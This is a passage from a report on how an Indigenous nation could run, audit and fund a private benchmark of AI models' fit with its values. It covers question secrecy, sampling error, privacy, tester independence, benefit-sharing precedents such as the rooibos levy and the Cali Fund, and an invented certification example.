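Outsiders can learn much of what they need to know about a test without seeing the live questions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests over 50 models in 30 languages, including Quechua and Guarani, with private questions. It reports the results for each language, describes in detail how linguists wrote and checked the questions, and gives examples that are not part of the live test. The Nation could do the same, and also publish the number of questions on each topic, how it chose respondents, the scoring rule, and the score that a random guesser would get. The guesser's score would have shown that the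 university's 81 was weak evidence, since a guesser could score about 80.

For M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a settled written standard, so that educated speakers would mostly agree on whether a sentence is correct. A value benchmark lacks this advantage, so readers can't assume that its hidden answers are beyond dispute. The Nation should therefore also report how far its members disagreed.

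A published method doesn't prove that the tester followed it or kept the same questions. A digital fingerprint can help show that the questions stayed the same. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the code. *CleanScore* kept its new questions private until scoring was complete, then released its files with a fingerprint for each one. The Nation could publish the fingerprint before testing any model and keep the file itself private. An auditor who was later allowed to see the file could confirm that nobody had replaced the hard questions after a favoured model failed them. The Nation should add some random text to the file and fingerprint the whole file, because if it fingerprinted a short answer by itself, an outsider could work out the answer by calculating the codes of all four options.

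The Nation could also release part of the test. In *The Faetar Benchmark*, Ong, Robertson and colleagues (2024) embargoed the answers to their speech-recognition test for Faetar, a little-spoken language of southern Italy, so that researchers could not adjust their software to match them. For a value benchmark, the Nation could publish the harmless questions without the reference answers, so that anyone could see whether the wording was fair. Developers could still write their own answers and train on those, so the Nation would want to keep other questions private.

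*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends choosing those reserved questions at random when the test is first written. It also recommends putting a canary, a unique string of characters, in the public files, because a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. An auditor could ask for the reserved questions under an agreement not to share them, then check whether a model did suspiciously better on the public ones. Because the questions were chosen at random, a large difference would be hard to attribute to one set being easier. Questions containing restricted stories would have to stay out of both sets.

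#### Whose computer runs the model

The Nation can run downloadable models on its own computers, so the questions stay there. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato describes this general approach in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026): "Sovereign AI is about keeping the technology within your own environment". Disconnecting the computers from the internet also stops the models from looking up answers. The Nation would need suitable computers and someone to maintain them, and the largest models need expensive computers.

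The most widely used models are not available for download. The developer and the Nation may therefore need to work together on a test, but neither wants to hand over its own material, which is the model in one case and the questions in the other. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run the test without this exchange, using secure hardware, a part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions and the scoring program, and the hardware runs the test. It then produces a cryptographic proof that this program ran on this model, and the result goes to a public register. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

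Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype with Llama-3.1, a downloadable model that is now old. The developer of a closed model would have to agree to take part, and both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The proof would also cover only the calculation, so the hardware would certify a meaningless score if the questions were bad.

#### What an auditor would do

Someone from outside the community therefore has to read the questions. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), a study of AI models and Indian culture, proposes community-run auditing bodies that would decide what cultural knowledge to record and on what conditions outsiders may use it. Such a body could let an outside auditor read the questions on the Nation's premises for a week, but not copy them.

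The auditor could compare the questions with the published description, recalculate some scores from the raw answers, and rerun one model. She could also interview 20 randomly chosen members about whether the questions made sense to them. She would then publish her opinion and list any parts of the test she was not allowed to see. A family might reasonably refuse to show her the winter story. Readers could accept one withheld question in 200, but they would have more reason to worry if 80 were withheld.

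The choice of auditor matters too. A company will distrust the Nation's lawyer, and the Nation may distrust a professor whose laboratory the company supports. A reviewer from another Indigenous nation who knows some statistics might be acceptable to both.

### The margin of error in a small population

Even a perfectly honest test has to estimate what members think from those who answer. Suppose a people has 600 adults, and 200 of them, chosen at random, answer a question. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

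**margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))**

where *p* is the share who chose an option, *n* is the number of respondents and *N* is the number of adults. The second square root makes the margin smaller because the team has already asked a third of the whole population. The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5. It is then 1.96 × 0.0354 × 0.817 = 0.057, or about ±5.7 percentage points. In about 19 samples out of 20, the result would be within 5.7 points of what the team would have found by asking everybody.

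| Respondents | Margin with 600 adults | Margin in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| 300 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |
| 400 | ±2.8 points | ±4.9 points |

The same number of interviews can give a more precise result for a small people than for a large one, so CommunityBench's weaker results for small forums may not apply to a proper survey.

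This margin affects the models' scores. Suppose the true shares among the 600 adults were those of the winter-story question: 10%, 25%, 45% and 20%. A model that matched them exactly should score 100, but because the 200 respondents would differ a little from the rest, it would score about 96 on average under the university's rule. Reaching a pass mark of 98 would depend mostly on luck. Adding more questions would not remove the loss of about 4 points, because sampling error can lower a perfect model's score but never raise it.

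The model's answers also vary. If the team asks it a question 100 times, each option's share of the answers has a margin of error of up to about ±10 percentage points. The team can easily reduce this by asking more often. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) sets a sensible rule: publish no figures for a model until repeated runs have shown how much its results vary. It also warns that a test with few questions and few repeats cannot establish differences smaller than the noise.

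None of these calculations hold if the 200 respondents volunteered. If 90 of them chose option C, the survey result is 45%, but nobody knows what the other 400 adults think. If none of them would choose C, the true figure is 15%, and if all of them would, it is about 82%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the ±5.7 margin does not account for this kind of error. A tester that keeps its questions secret can still publish how it chose people, how many refused and how many adults are in the community, and readers should distrust a tester that does not.

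### Privacy in small groups

Results for separate groups are less precise. If 120 of the 600 adults live in one village and 40 of those 120 answer, the margin of error for that village is about ±13 percentage points.

Detailed results can also expose the people who answered, even without their names. Suppose five women under 30 in the village answered a question about obeying the council on a family matter, and the report shows that 100% of them said no. Anyone who knows the five women now knows each one's answer.

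Leaving the row for the five women out of the report may not be enough, because readers can work out the missing figures by subtraction. If the report says that 90 of all 200 respondents chose option C, and that 87 of the 195 respondents outside this group did, then three of the five women chose it. The team has to hide another figure as well, or combine small groups before publishing. It should also set a minimum group size in advance, such as ten respondents, though even ten people can all give the same answer, which would reveal what each of them chose.

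Community control does not automatically protect members' privacy. A stranger at a distant university probably couldn't identify the five women, but a council employee who went to school with them could. The Nation might therefore keep the questions and the combined results, and have an outside statistician hold the individual replies until they are deleted. Some members would object to any outsider holding their data, so the team should ask members before the survey which risk worries them more.

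### Independence from developers and from the community's own products

Te Hiku built both the test and the model that did best on it, and it has products to promote. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's transcription tool, kaituhi.nz, and Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project to help smaller Indigenous communities create their own language tools. Scoop (2024) reported that Te Hiku's tools were 92% accurate and the best in the world. In the same article, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, who co-authored the benchmark, criticised the quality of Google's and OpenAI's Māori. He may well have been right, but outsiders can't use the test to confirm it because only Te Hiku holds it.

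Nothing suggests that Te Hiku manipulated its results, and AI companies have little standing to object to the arrangement, since OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified and tracked its own models' progress with it. But rival companies could run SWE-bench Verified themselves and get their own figures, which they can't do with Te Hiku's test.

Te Taumata also does not need to satisfy outsiders to be useful. Te Hiku made it to decide which version of its software to keep, and has good reason to want accurate results because its own listeners would get worse transcripts if the test were misleading. A tester that announces its results to the public has a different incentive, because customers and funders will act on a favourable score whether or not it is accurate.

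A tester may be too lenient if it depends on the developer, or too harsh if it competes with it. If the Sorrel River Nation has licensed its recordings to the developer, or the developer has hired several of its members, the Nation has a reason to be lenient. Payment for testing can have the same effect. If the Nation sells its own chatbot, it has a reason to be hard on the developer's model and easy on its own. It could do this without noticing, by choosing questions on subjects that its own engineers happened to have worked on.

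The Nation could reduce both problems by keeping the people who run the test apart from those who build or license products. The product team should never see the live questions. The testers should set the scoring rule before testing, report every version they test, including those that score badly, and list the Nation's financial ties to each developer beside the scores.

A supplier of data can also ask for checks, as RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, did in an agreement with Te Hiku. RNZ gave Te Hiku access to archive recordings on conditions that included no financial gain from the access and no reuse beyond what they had agreed. The terms also called for a review of the resulting tools, covering how they handle dialects and how accurately they transcribe names no longer in use. The review is a chance to check the tools against something other than the builder's own benchmark, though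 it doesn't give anyone access to Te Taumata.

In a community of 600 adults, it is hard to keep a chatbot's testers independent of the team that makes it, because the head of testing may be the product manager's sister. The community could ask another nation's review board to test its chatbot, and offer to test that nation's products in return. Each might then go easy on the other, so an outside auditor should rerun some of both sides' tests.

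## How benefits from a benchmark could be shared

To run an honest test, the Sorrel River Nation would have to pay interviewers, a statistician and perhaps an auditor, while a company whose model passed could use the result to win customers. CARE's principle of Collective Benefit obliges the company to share that gain but sets no rate. Agreements about plants and genetic data do set rates, and some have been in force long enough to show whether companies pay.

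### What a benchmark is worth, and to whom

A developer could gain a better reputation. It could also gain customers, since a school district or museum might buy only models that have passed. If the Nation allowed training on the answers, the developer could also improve its model, which is probably the most valuable of these benefits to the developer.

The Nation's possible gains correspond to the three parts of Collective Benefit.

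| What the Nation could gain | Example | Part of Collective Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | The developer corrects the advice its model gives about old recordings. | Inclusive development and innovation |
| Skills | The developer pays for two members to train as testers. | Inclusive development and innovation |
| Warning of harm | The council learns that a model gets sacred stories wrong, and tells the Nation's school. | Improved governance and citizen engagement |
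| Income | The Nation receives a fee or a share of sales. | Equitable outcomes |

A people with its own software can benefit directly from its test, as Te Hiku did when it used Te Taumata to improve its transcription. A nation without engineers has to rely on the developer to act on the results, so its agreement should require the developer to fix listed faults by a set date. The agreement should also specify the training the nation wants. Otherwise the developer might offer free chatbot subscriptions, which cost it little and recruit new customers.

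### Contracts under the Nagoya Protocol

The Nagoya Protocol is a 2010 treaty under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. A company that wants to study a country's plants, or a community's knowledge of them, must generally get consent and negotiate a contract. The treaty suggests many forms of benefit, including upfront fees, royalties, joint research and training. It does not cover a people's opinions about museums, so it would not bind a benchmark team, but the team could use the same method.

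A contract over rooibos, a South African plant sold worldwide as herbal tea, shows how benefits can be shared. In 2010 critics accused the food company Nestlé of biopiracy (taking and patenting genetic resources and knowledge without consent) for filing patents involving rooibos extracts. Wynberg (2020), in *Rooibos*, reports that Nestlé's South African company reached an agreement in 2014 with two councils representing the San and the Khoi, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa. The councils were to share 3% of net sales of a new tea product for vending machines.

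A contract suits a held-out test because a company that wants its model tested has to accept the Nation's terms. Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence already sets conditions on the use of its data. But the Nestlé agreement came four years after the accusation and covered only one product. A developer that wanted to test its model against the values of hundreds of peoples would need hundreds of contracts, and would probably start with the peoples who asked for the least.

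### The rooibos levy

South Africa then sought an agreement covering the whole rooibos industry. A government-commissioned study found "no evidence to dispute" the San and Khoi's claim to be the rightful holders of traditional knowledge about the plant. Negotiators reached an agreement in March 2019, according to Wynberg, and the government dates the signing to November. The government says the negotiations took nine years, whereas Engineering News' *Landmark deal to give Khoi and San benefit-sharing levy in Rooibos* reports four, perhaps because it leaves out the years before formal talks.

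Rooibos processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the farm-gate price, the price they pay farmers for the harvested plant. A government fund splits the money equally between a Khoi trust and a San trust. The South African Government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone* puts the first year's payment at R6,138,961.25 for each trust, or about R12.3 million in all. For a 1.5% levy to raise that much, the ten processors must have bought about R819 million of rooibos.

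With a flat rate, nobody has to calculate how much of the price of a cup of tea comes from San and Khoi knowledge. That would be hopeless, because many other people contributed too. Wynberg describes how a local woman, Tryntjie Swarts, found where to collect rooibos seed in the 1920s, which helped the industry expand, and how farmers and researchers later improved the growing and processing.

A levy on the harvest is simple, but it takes no share of the markup when a shop in London sells the tea, or of the profits from a patented rooibos cosmetic. Wynberg counted 141 patent entries for rooibos by 2018, up from 95 in 2009, and thought the government had given too little attention to the research side of the industry. A charge for each test of an AI model would likewise take no share of the profits if the company later used the Nation's answers to train a chatbot.

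Dividing the money within each people is a separate problem. The Khoi trust planned to require a formal business plan from any community that wanted funds, which favours communities with someone who can write one. Indigenous farming communities were to receive part of the Khoi trust's money, but the agreement did not specify how much. A Sorrel River agreement would need to settle in advance how much goes to the council, the families who keep the stories, and the members who answered the survey.

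The terms may be changing. The government began a review after the pilot year, and an October 2026 RSG radio item, *Rekord-uitvoere van rooibos*, mentions a new access-and-benefit agreement. In *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea*, published the same month, Trapido (2026) credited South Africa's agreements on rooibos and two other plants with recognising traditional knowledge but called for more transparency.

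### The Cali Fund

Companies can download genetic sequences from public databases without visiting the country where the plant or microbe lives, so there may be nobody to sign a contract with. In 2024 a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, set up a shared fund for such cases. The founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), applies to companies that use the data and exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. These companies should pay 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue into the fund. Public universities and databases are not expected to pay.

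At those rates, a company with $2 billion in revenue and $300 million in profit would pay $2 million based on revenue or $3 million based on profit. If it could choose, it would presumably pay the $2 million. Revenue is the cheaper basis for any company whose profit is more than 10% of its revenue. A company that made a loss would owe nothing based on profit, and an AI developer can make a loss despite enormous sales.

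At least half of the fund should support needs that Indigenous Peoples and local communities identify themselves, so at least $1 million of this company's $2 million would go to them. But the decision applies this share only "where appropriate" and subject to national law, and the money may pass through government authorities. The Khmer Krom, whose government denies that they are Indigenous, could not count on receiving any.

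The decision cites CARE among the principles that database operators should consider. Its list of industries includes AI services related to genetic sequences, so a company that designs drugs with AI might owe money, but one that tests its chatbot on Sorrel River values would not.

The Cali Fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix had paid $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000, and two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that in 2025 the fund received one contribution of $1,000, earned $6.95 in interest and distributed nothing. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was the first to promise a contribution but had paid nothing when TierraViva's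 money arrived, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

Payment is voluntary, and a policy adviser at Plant-for-the-Planet, a non-profit, told the news agency AFP that no country had a law encouraging companies to contribute. A company that pays therefore bears a cost that its competitors avoid. Companies also want safeguards on how the money is spent and assurance that they won't have to pay again under national laws. The pharmaceutical industry's federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken assumptions about how companies discover medicines.

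At the next conference, COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, the president submitted a draft decision on digital sequence information. It would keep the rates and allow early payouts only once the fund held $150 million. The fund had less than 0.005% of that. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, so these terms or similar ones probably now apply.

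| | Who pays | Rate | Who receives the money | Why companies would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé contract, 2014 | One company | 3% of a product's net sales | San and Khoi councils | They signed a contract. |
| Rooibos agreement, 2019 | Ten processors | 1.5% of the farm-gate price | San and Khoi trusts | They need a licence. |
| Cali Fund, 2024 | Larger users of genetic data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | At least half to Indigenous Peoples and local communities | Governments and the UN encourage them to. |

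The first rooibos payment was worth roughly a hundred times everything the Cali Fund had collected. According to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*, the rooibos industry negotiated because it feared that without an agreement it would not get a licence to operate. A fund for value benchmarks would need similar pressure. For example, public agencies could refuse to buy a model from a developer that had not contributed.

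Even a fully funded scheme might do little for a small Indigenous people. Suppose AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund for Indigenous values data, and half went to the world's roughly 476 million Indigenous people in proportion to population. The Sorrel River Nation, with 4,000 members, would receive about $4,200 a year, which might not pay for one survey. The COP17 draft would divide 20% of the relevant money equally among countries. If the values fund instead divided 20% of the Indigenous half equally among some 5,000 Indigenous peoples, and the rest by population, the Nation's total would rise to about $23,400.

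### How much of a model's income comes from one people

The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on products that use genetic data. The same choice is harder to make for a language model, because it is a single product trained on text from millions of sources.

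One method is to divide revenue by word count. Suppose the Nation's writings supplied 5 million of the 10 trillion words in a model's training data. That is one word in two million, so the Nation's share of $2 billion in revenue would be $1,000, and a 0.1% levy on that share would be $1.

A company can profit from a good score without training on any of the benchmark's questions, so counting words misses most of what a benchmark does. Another method is to count the sales that depended on the score. If museums and schools spent $400,000 on the model because it had passed the Nation's test, Nestlé's rate of 3% would give the Nation $12,000. However, it is difficult to show why each customer bought the model. This may be possible where a contract requires a pass, but not for the millions of people who subscribe for other reasons.

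Researchers can estimate how strongly particular training texts influence a model's answers, but these estimates do not show how much money an answer earned. The Nation would do better to charge for events that leave a record, such as a test, a licence to train on the answers, or the use of its name in an advertisement. The rooibos levy is similarly charged on processors' purchases, which are much easier to measure than the value of ancient knowledge.

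### Paying the tester without buying the result

Suppose the Nation tests ten models a year and five meet its standard. It could charge $40,000 for each model that passes, charge $20,000 for each test, or receive a fixed $200,000 a year from a fund to which all developers contribute. If it tested honestly, its income would be the same under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Income if five models pass | Income if the Nation lowers its standard and nine pass |
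|---|---|---|
| $40,000 for each pass | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| $20,000 for each test | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 a year from a pooled fund | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Charging only for passes gives the Nation a $160,000 incentive to be lenient. The Nation also earns nothing for finding that a model is harmful, though that finding may be the test's most useful result for its members. Taking a share of the certified model's sales would be worse, because the Nation would lose income every year after withdrawing a certificate.

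A flat fee, paid before testing starts, removes that incentive but can create the opposite one. A company whose model fails may pay for another attempt, so the tester gains by failing models that nearly passed. Including one retest in the price would help. The company could also choose not to return after a bad result, which gives the tester a reason to please it. An agreement covering several years, with no right to cancel over a low score, would reduce this problem.

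A pooled fund separates the tester's income from any one developer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something similar with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show that the pool alone would have been enough, which suggests that a fund for AI tests should pay for rechecks too.

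Under a pool, a tester with a guaranteed grant has less reason to work hard, and whoever distributes the grants could punish a tester for an unwelcome result. The Cali Fund's experience also suggests that a voluntary pool might never have $200,000 to give. A flat fee is therefore the more realistic starting point for a single nation, but a pool would be better if governments made developers contribute. University researchers and the Nation's own members should pay little or nothing, because otherwise only companies could afford to check a model.

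Payments for training on the answers should go to a separate community trust, and the testers' salaries should not depend on those payments. A company that contributes to the Cali Fund is entitled to a certificate stating that it shared its benefits fairly that year. A benchmark fund could issue a similar document, but customers might mistake it for proof that a model had passed, so it should be called a receipt and kept separate from the test results.

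### The objection that payment turns values into a commodity

Some opponents would reject all of these arrangements because, in their view, putting a price on a people's values treats those values as goods. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, objected to markets in nature on similar grounds at the end of COP17. In its speech, published by Forest & Finance as *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the alliance criticised schemes that turn "living territories into tradeable assets" and said that "communities' rights cannot be traded away". It also warned that the fund's wider system must not become another route for extracting and commercialising genetic resources without consent.

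One worry is that paying a community for a benchmark could affect what the community puts in it. A family might feel pressure to offer its winter story because a test with rare material earns a higher fee, and a council might prefer questions that models answer well, because satisfied companies return. A company that has paid may also come to think it bought the Nation's consent. Poverty makes these problems worse, because a Nation that needs the money for its school is in a weak position to refuse.

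Defenders of payment can reply that the company pays for work and for permission to use the results, much as a client pays for a translator's time without buying her language. If the community refused payment, it would do the work for free, and developers would still profit from models trained on what people have written. Income can also support what the objectors want to protect. The San trust, for example, intends to spend part of its rooibos money on protecting cultural heritage.

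This reply works for interviews, translation and testing, where members do identifiable work. It is much weaker for restricted knowledge, because paying a family for a sacred story does not reduce the harm of putting it in a test. The Nation could keep such material out of any paid arrangement, and pay respondents the same amount whatever they answer. It should also avoid relying on test fees to fund its school or clinic, so that it can still afford to refuse a company.

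## How a community-governed certificate could work

Even if the Sorrel River Nation has settled who consents to a test of its values, who keeps the questions and who pays for the work, it still needs a way to turn a result into a public statement that a company can quote and the Nation can withdraw. No Indigenous people appears to have issued such a certificate for an AI model, but parts of one already exist in a technical standard, a set of labels, a licence and a method for assessing institutions.

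### Recording where data came from

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, authorised work on a standard for Indigenous Peoples' data in June 2020 and published it in November 2025 as IEEE 2890-2025 (IEEE, 2025). The standard explains how to record the provenance of such data, meaning their origin and what has happened to them since. IEEE wants people to embed this record in the data digitally, so that later users can still identify whose data they are and, where appropriate, share benefits.

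A record attached to the question about the winter story could list the family that supplied the knowledge, the limits of that family's consent, and every model that has received the question. If the family changed its mind, the Nation would know which companies to contact. The record might reveal private information, such as which family keeps which story, so the Nation would have to decide who may read it.

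The standard covers machines as well as people. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the group that wrote it, says in the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world's* (2025) that some "data actors" are now algorithms, "but ultimately people are responsible". An AI company that followed the standard would be responsible if its collection software lost a record.

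IEEE 2890-2025 is a recommended practice, IEEE's term for advice rather than requirements, so nobody can enforce it unless a funder or a contract makes it compulsory. Carroll presents it as something nations can point to where universities and governments have no policy. It also does not settle who may use the data, so a company could take the winter story without asking and accurately record that it did so.

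The group consulted Indigenous communities through two webinars in 2023, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance*. The Alliance expects many more standards to follow, and a standard for AI tests would be a natural addition.

### Labels that state a community's rules

Traditional Knowledge Labels are digital tags that communities use to tell outsiders their rules for using community material. Local Contexts, the non-profit behind the labels, lets communities customise them and attach them to datasets, publications, websites and museum items. Its *TK Labels* explains that they are meant for cultural heritage already circulating outside the community. Researchers and institutions can attach a separate tag, called a Notice, to show that Indigenous people have an interest in the data. DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* says Notices can serve as placeholders.

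Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, gives the example of the Passamaquoddy tribe of northeastern North America, whose labels appear on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. A related set of ten Biocultural Labels covers research data, including genetic data. Three Māori tribes have applied them to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes. One of these labels means that a community has set conditions of consent, and another means that it is open to commercial use.

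The labels are not legally enforceable, as Kukutai acknowledges. They help a curator who wants to respect them, but a program that gathers training text can copy a question and drop its label. The Nation could therefore put labels on the harmless sample questions it publishes and keep the live test off the internet.

### A licence that users sign

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built Te Taumata, uses a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence for its software. One version covers the Papa Reo API, which lets outside programs use Te Hiku's language tools. Anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses as surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

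Te Hiku can enforce these terms as a contract, and it can also cut off a user's access, which is faster than going to court. But the contract binds only the people who signed it, not someone who gets Te Hiku's material from a careless user.

Te Hiku Media's licences differ on who is the guardian of users' data. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, data that passes through the tools stays under the guardianship of whoever submitted it. For the pronunciation app Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of what users share. A test also needs a clear rule on who is the guardian of its data, because running it produces a file containing both the Nation's questions and the company's replies.

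Te Hiku calls its licence "a living license" and expects to revise it. Revising it helps Te Hiku respond to new kinds of misuse, but a company's lawyers will want to know which version the company signed. The licence also takes work to run. Te Hiku Media says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters.

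### Grading institutions

The CARE Data Maturity Model is a set of criteria and indicators for judging how well an organisation or project follows the CARE principles. The indicators are measurable actions covering policies, practices, relationships and data infrastructure. According to SciDataCon's *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (2025), the model's developers presented their progress at a research-data conference in Brisbane in October 2025, where they sought feedback and discussed how to turn the model into a web tool.

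A poor assessment would carry no penalty unless a funder or customer imposed one. The model is also for assessing institutions, and an AI company could look after Indigenous data well while selling a chatbot that gives bad advice about sacred stories. The Nation could use the indicators to judge the company's conduct, but would still need a test for its chatbot.

### Mandate and consent agreement

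The procedure below draws on these tools, tribal data agreements, and safeguards against leaks and conflicts of interest. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and all the names and figures in the example are invented. The Sorrel River Nation has 4,000 members, 2,800 of them adults. A company called Larkfield wants to sell its chatbot, Heron 4.2, to museums and schools in the region.

The first step is a **mandate**, a public resolution in which the council creates a five-person certification board and limits what it may decide. A small council could adapt an existing resolution. The Northwest Tribal Epidemiology Center's *DSA Overview Document* (2026) includes a draft resolution for tribes joining the center's data sharing agreement, and describes what the agreement does and doesn't do.

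The resolution should not assume that everything members know belongs to the Nation. Belarde-Lewis, Littletree and colleagues (2024), in *Centering Relationality and CARE for Stewardship of Indigenous Research Data*, report a conversation about storytelling that a scholar had recorded with a Cherokee elder and family. When a librarian asked about a tribal archive, the scholar replied that it was complicated because "this is family knowledge". The Sorrel River resolution therefore requires each family's agreement before the test uses its stories. Two of the three families that keep winter stories agree. The third refuses, so the board leaves its stories out.

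Next, the Nation and Larkfield sign a **consent agreement**. They could start from two templates from Washington State, the American Indian Health Commission's *Model Tribal Data Sharing Agreement* and the Washington State Department of Health's *DSA Checklist* (2024). Both cover public health data, but they treat a tribe as a sovereign government and provide for its informed consent to how others use its data or share it with third parties.

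Larkfield agrees to pay a flat fee in advance, allow a bad score to be published, and never store the questions or train on them. It must also give 14 days' notice before changing the model. Open Sovereignty Lab's *Digital Colonization and Consent* points out that free, prior and informed consent traditionally assumes a discrete project, whereas an AI product keeps changing. The agreement therefore lists the events that require new consent, including a new use, a new language, and a sale of the company.

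### Questions and reference answers

Twelve members, including elders, teachers, young people and members who live in the city, meet for a week to write the test questions. They write 120 situations that a user might bring to Heron, 40 in each of three areas: visits and hospitality, recordings and stories, and language and schooling. A computer picks 20 from each area for the live test, and the board keeps the other 60 in reserve.

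Some test questions ask Heron to tell a restricted story, but no question contains one. A member of the family that keeps the story reads the replies and will recognise it if it appears, so the test can detect a leak without creating another copy. If Heron reveals the story, the family decides what happens to that reply.

To collect the answers, an outside statistician draws 400 adults at random, and 300 agree to a paid interview. Each considers 60 situations, so every situation gets about 150 answers, with a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points. That margin does not account for any difference between the 300 who agreed and the 100 who declined.

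Respondents may approve more than one course of action, or answer "that is not for me to say". If at least 70% approve of an action, a reply that recommends it counts as acceptable. In 12 of the 60 live situations, no action reaches 70%, so an acceptable reply has to tell the user that members disagree and suggest whom to ask.

### The held-out run and the panel's review

Larkfield will not hand over its model, so the **held-out run** takes place on secure hardware that hides the model from the Nation and the questions from Larkfield. The testers ask each of the 60 live questions ten times and collect 600 replies.

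A panel of nine then reviews the model's replies. Three panellists judge each of the 600 replies, and the majority decides. At two minutes each, the 1,800 judgements take 60 hours, or just under seven hours per panellist. The panellists judge the replies against the survey results rather than their own opinions, and an outside auditor rechecks a sample.

The panel also judges one stock reply to every question: "Please ask the Sorrel River Nation before you do anything." This reply is acceptable for 33 of the 60 questions (55%), so passing at 60% would show very little about a model. Before the run, the board set the pass mark at 85% overall and 75% in each area, and required that the model disclose no restricted knowledge.

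| Area | Heron 4.2, live questions | Heron 4.3, reserve questions |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and hospitality | 186 of 200 (93%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Recordings and stories | 142 of 200 (71%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Language and schooling | 184 of 200 (92%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| **All replies** | **512 of 600 (85.3%)** | **534 of 600 (89.0%)** |

Heron 4.2 passes overall but fails on recordings and stories. The board tells Larkfield that the chatbot tends to treat old recordings as free to publish, but it does not reveal the questions. Six weeks later Larkfield returns with Heron 4.3, which passes when tested on the reserve questions.

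The 89% score is less precise than one based on 600 independent replies, because ten replies to the same question are usually much alike. If the share of acceptable replies varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 25/√60, or about six points. Heron 4.3 might have scored 84% on another 60 questions of the same kind, and failed. A stricter board could require a score of about 91%, so that the whole margin is above the pass mark.

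### Decision, publication and appeal

The certification board makes the **decision**, and it can refuse a certificate even if Heron passes. It also looks at Larkfield's conduct, perhaps using the CARE indicators, and asks whether the company trained Heron on the Nation's recordings without permission. The board votes four to one in favour and gives written reasons, including the dissenting member's.

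**Publication** covers the scores for both versions, the method, the number of people who declined an interview, and any financial ties between the Nation and Larkfield. The agreement requires the board to publish the scores even if it refuses a certificate, so it cannot hide an awkward result.

Larkfield or any member of the Nation then has 30 days to **appeal** to three reviewers from another nation's research board. The reviewers can correct a reference answer, a scoring error or a breach of the procedure, but cannot replace the original board's judgement with their own. Suppose an elder shows that interviewers misread a word in two of the reserve questions about schooling. The reviewers remove both questions, to which Heron gave 20 acceptable replies, and its score falls to 514 of 580, or 88.6%.

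### The wording of the certificate

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Statement | Heron 4.3 met the Sorrel River Nation's standard for matching its members' values in the uses listed below. |
| Issued by | The Certification Board of the Sorrel River Nation, under a public resolution of its council |
| Model version | Heron 4.3, build 217, made by Larkfield |
| Language | English only |
| Uses covered | Answering questions from museum staff, teachers and visitors about visits, recordings, and language and schooling |
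| Date | Issued 1 March 2027. Valid until 31 August 2027, or until Larkfield changes the model, if that is sooner. |
| Pass mark | 85% of replies acceptable overall, 75% in each area, and no disclosure of restricted knowledge |
| Result | 88.6% overall and 84% in the weakest area, on 58 private questions. Other questions could have changed the overall result by about six points. |
| Source of the standard | Interviews with 300 of the Nation's 2,800 adults |
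| What this does not claim | Heron does not speak for the Nation, and not every member approves of it. It will sometimes be wrong. Nobody has agreed to let Larkfield train on the Nation's knowledge. The certificate does not cover other versions or languages, legal or medical advice, or the stories of a family that chose not to take part. |

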